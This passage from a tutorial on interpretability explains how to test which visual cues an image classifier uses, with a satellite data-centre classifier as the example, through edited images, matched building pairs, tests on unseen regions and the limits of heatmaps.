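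As an alternative, they propose changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the feature, and we want to know whether changes of up to $\delta$ can move it by at least $\varepsilon$. A program tries $n$ random values and answers yes if any of them moves the output by more than $\varepsilon$. It never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

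$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92% for one pixel. For a watermark of ten pixels that can vary independently, the number of runs rises to roughly 20,000. Editing a whole object avoids most of these runs, because the analyst tests one meaningful change instead of every combination of pixel values.

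### Predicting the classifier's answers

If heatmaps help people understand a classifier, people who have seen them should be better at predicting its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. The heatmaps' usefulness varied widely between scenarios. Colin and colleagues conclude that better scores for existing methods won't be enough and that users also need other kinds of information.

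Adebayo and colleagues summarise two further studies. In one, by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. In the other, Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did.

People may also have poor intuitions about which parts of a satellite tile a network should use. Müller and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with the areas people looked at or marked when categorising pictures. For pictures of single objects, the areas people marked by hand resembled the network's maps most. For landscapes, the similarity was low no matter how the researchers recorded people's attention. Many satellite tiles are more like landscapes than like pictures of single objects.

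The choice of test images also matters in a prediction study. If an analyst has to predict the data-centre classifier's answers for typical data centres and empty fields, the beliefs "it uses fans" and "it uses large roofs" lead to the same predictions, and both will seem correct. The test needs tiles for which the two beliefs lead to different predictions, such as a large warehouse without fans or a small building with many fans. The analyst can then tell which belief is correct from the classifier's scores for these tiles, without interpreting a heatmap.

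### Removing and inserting cooling units

The most direct experiment changes the cooling units and leaves the rest of the tile alone.

1. Choose at random about 100 tiles with visible cooling units that the classifier labels "data centre".
2. Make a copy of each tile and replace the units with roof or ground from the same tile.
3. Make a control copy in which a patch of the same size and shape elsewhere on the roof is replaced in the same way.
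4. Run the classifier on all three versions and record the "data centre" score minus the "other" score.

The effect of the units is the control copy's score minus the score of the copy without units. If the original tile scores 6, the control copy 5.5 and the copy without units 1, the units account for 4.5 points of the 5-point drop and the editing itself for 0.5.

The reverse experiment is to paste cooling units onto images of warehouses and count how many change from "other" to "data centre". This count is the cue score that Adebayo and colleagues used. This experiment also needs a control, such as pasting skylights or parked lorries of the same size. If these raise the score as much as the cooling units do, the classifier is probably responding to any regular row of boxes.

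Smaller edits can separate the properties that share a place:

| Possible cue | Edit |
|---|---|
| Fans | Cover the fan openings with plain lids and keep the boxes |
| Regular spacing | Move the boxes to irregular positions |
| Shadow | Brighten the shadow to match the ground around it |
| Roof colour | Darken the roof and leave the equipment unchanged |
| Roof texture | Smooth the surface inside the roof's outline |

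### Two classifiers with the same heatmap

Suppose two classifiers give a data-centre tile a score of 6 and produce identical heatmaps, bright along the edge where the cooling units stand. The analyst tests both classifiers on large and small buildings, with and without cooling units. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Large building | Small building |
|---|---|---|
| With cooling units | Classifier A: 6; classifier B: 6 | Classifier A: 5; classifier B: 1 |
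| Without cooling units | Classifier A: 1; classifier B: 5 | Classifier A: 0; classifier B: 0 |

Removing the units lowers classifier A's score by 5 for both sizes of building, while changing the size alters the score by only 1. Classifier A therefore relies mainly on equipment. For classifier B the numbers are reversed, so it relies mainly on size. A heatmap of the original tile can't show which feature each classifier relies on, because the contributions of 5 and 1 fall in the same cells and add up to 6 for both classifiers.

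Large buildings alone would be enough to tell A from B, but small buildings can reveal another kind of classifier. It might score 6 for a large building with units, 1 for a large building without them, 1 for a small building with them and 0 for a small building without them. On large buildings it behaves exactly like classifier A. On small buildings the units add only 1, so the score is high only when the building is large and has units.

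### Matched buildings

An analyst can answer the same question with unedited images by comparing pairs of buildings that have the same footprint, a similar roof colour and the same image source, but differ in whether cooling equipment is visible. Refrigerated warehouses are useful because they are large and often have cooling equipment outside, but aren't data centres. Data centres with indoor chillers are useful as the opposite case, because they are data centres without visible cooling equipment.

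If equipment made no difference to the score, the building with equipment would score higher in about half of the pairs. The chance that it would score higher in all ten pairs is about 1 in 1,000, so even a small set of pairs can give a clear result when the effect is strong. Matching for size also removes the link that made the published results of Joshua Clymer's data-centre classifier impossible to interpret.

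Matched buildings avoid the artefacts of editing, but they can differ in ways the analyst didn't match. A data centre with cooling towers may also have a substation and a row of generators in view. If matched pairs and edited tiles both indicate that the model uses the cooling equipment, the conclusion is much stronger, because the two experiments have different weaknesses.

### Unseen regions

A classifier that relies on a regional coincidence should do worse in other regions. In *PRISM-CAFO*, Hoque, Mandal and colleagues (2026) classified livestock farms in more than 38,000 aerial images from 20 US states, where barns can look like warehouses. They tested networks on a random fifth of the images and, separately, after splitting the images by location. They also tested a version of each network that also received information about barns, ponds and other structures, and county livestock statistics.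 The table shows F1 scores for ResNet-50.

| Network and test | Pigs | Poultry | Dairy | Beef | No livestock farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, random split | 0.866 | 0.735 | 0.486 | 0.551 | 0.937 |
| Plain, split by location | 0.680 | 0.685 | 0.301 | 0.124 | 0.932 |
| Extra information, random split | 0.876 | 0.811 | 0.642 | 0.684 | 0.963 |
| Extra information, split by location | 0.833 | 0.850 | 0.531 | 0.090 | 0.987 |

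The plain network recognised images without livestock farms almost equally well in both tests, but its scores for the types of farm fell when the split was not random, especially for beef. The random split had hidden this weakness because it can put neighbouring farms in both the training and test data. The extra information made the network more reliable for pigs, poultry and dairy, but not for beef.

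The analyst can't tell from the fall in the scores which cue failed. The network may have relied on local vegetation, or pig farms may look different in other areas. For the data-centre classifier, a new region is more informative if a known link doesn't hold there, for example because the region has many large warehouses or because its data centres keep their chillers indoors. If the classifier fails there, the analyst can edit the misclassified tiles to find out why.

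### Limits of edited images

The edit itself can change the score, as in the occlusion test, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this for their seal images. Pasted cooling units may have shadows pointing the wrong way or edges sharper than their surroundings. Software that fills gaps with generated texture can leave faint traces that a classifier may respond to. A control edit measures such effects only if it leaves similar traces.

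Covering the units with clean roof may lower the score even if the classifier never responded to them, because the tile may then look more like a warehouse. The analyst should therefore vary the filling here too. Pipes and shadows left after the edit can cause the opposite error by keeping the score high.

Editing one cue at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other, like the two clusters of cooling towers in the first section. The analyst therefore has to remove cues together as well as separately, and five possible cues already give 32 combinations.

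Edits also test only the cues that someone has thought of, the same difficulty participants had with the planted tags. False alarms are a good source of new cues to test. If the classifier labels a greenhouse and a bus depot as data centres, an analyst can look for what they share with data centres, then edit that feature to see whether the score changes.
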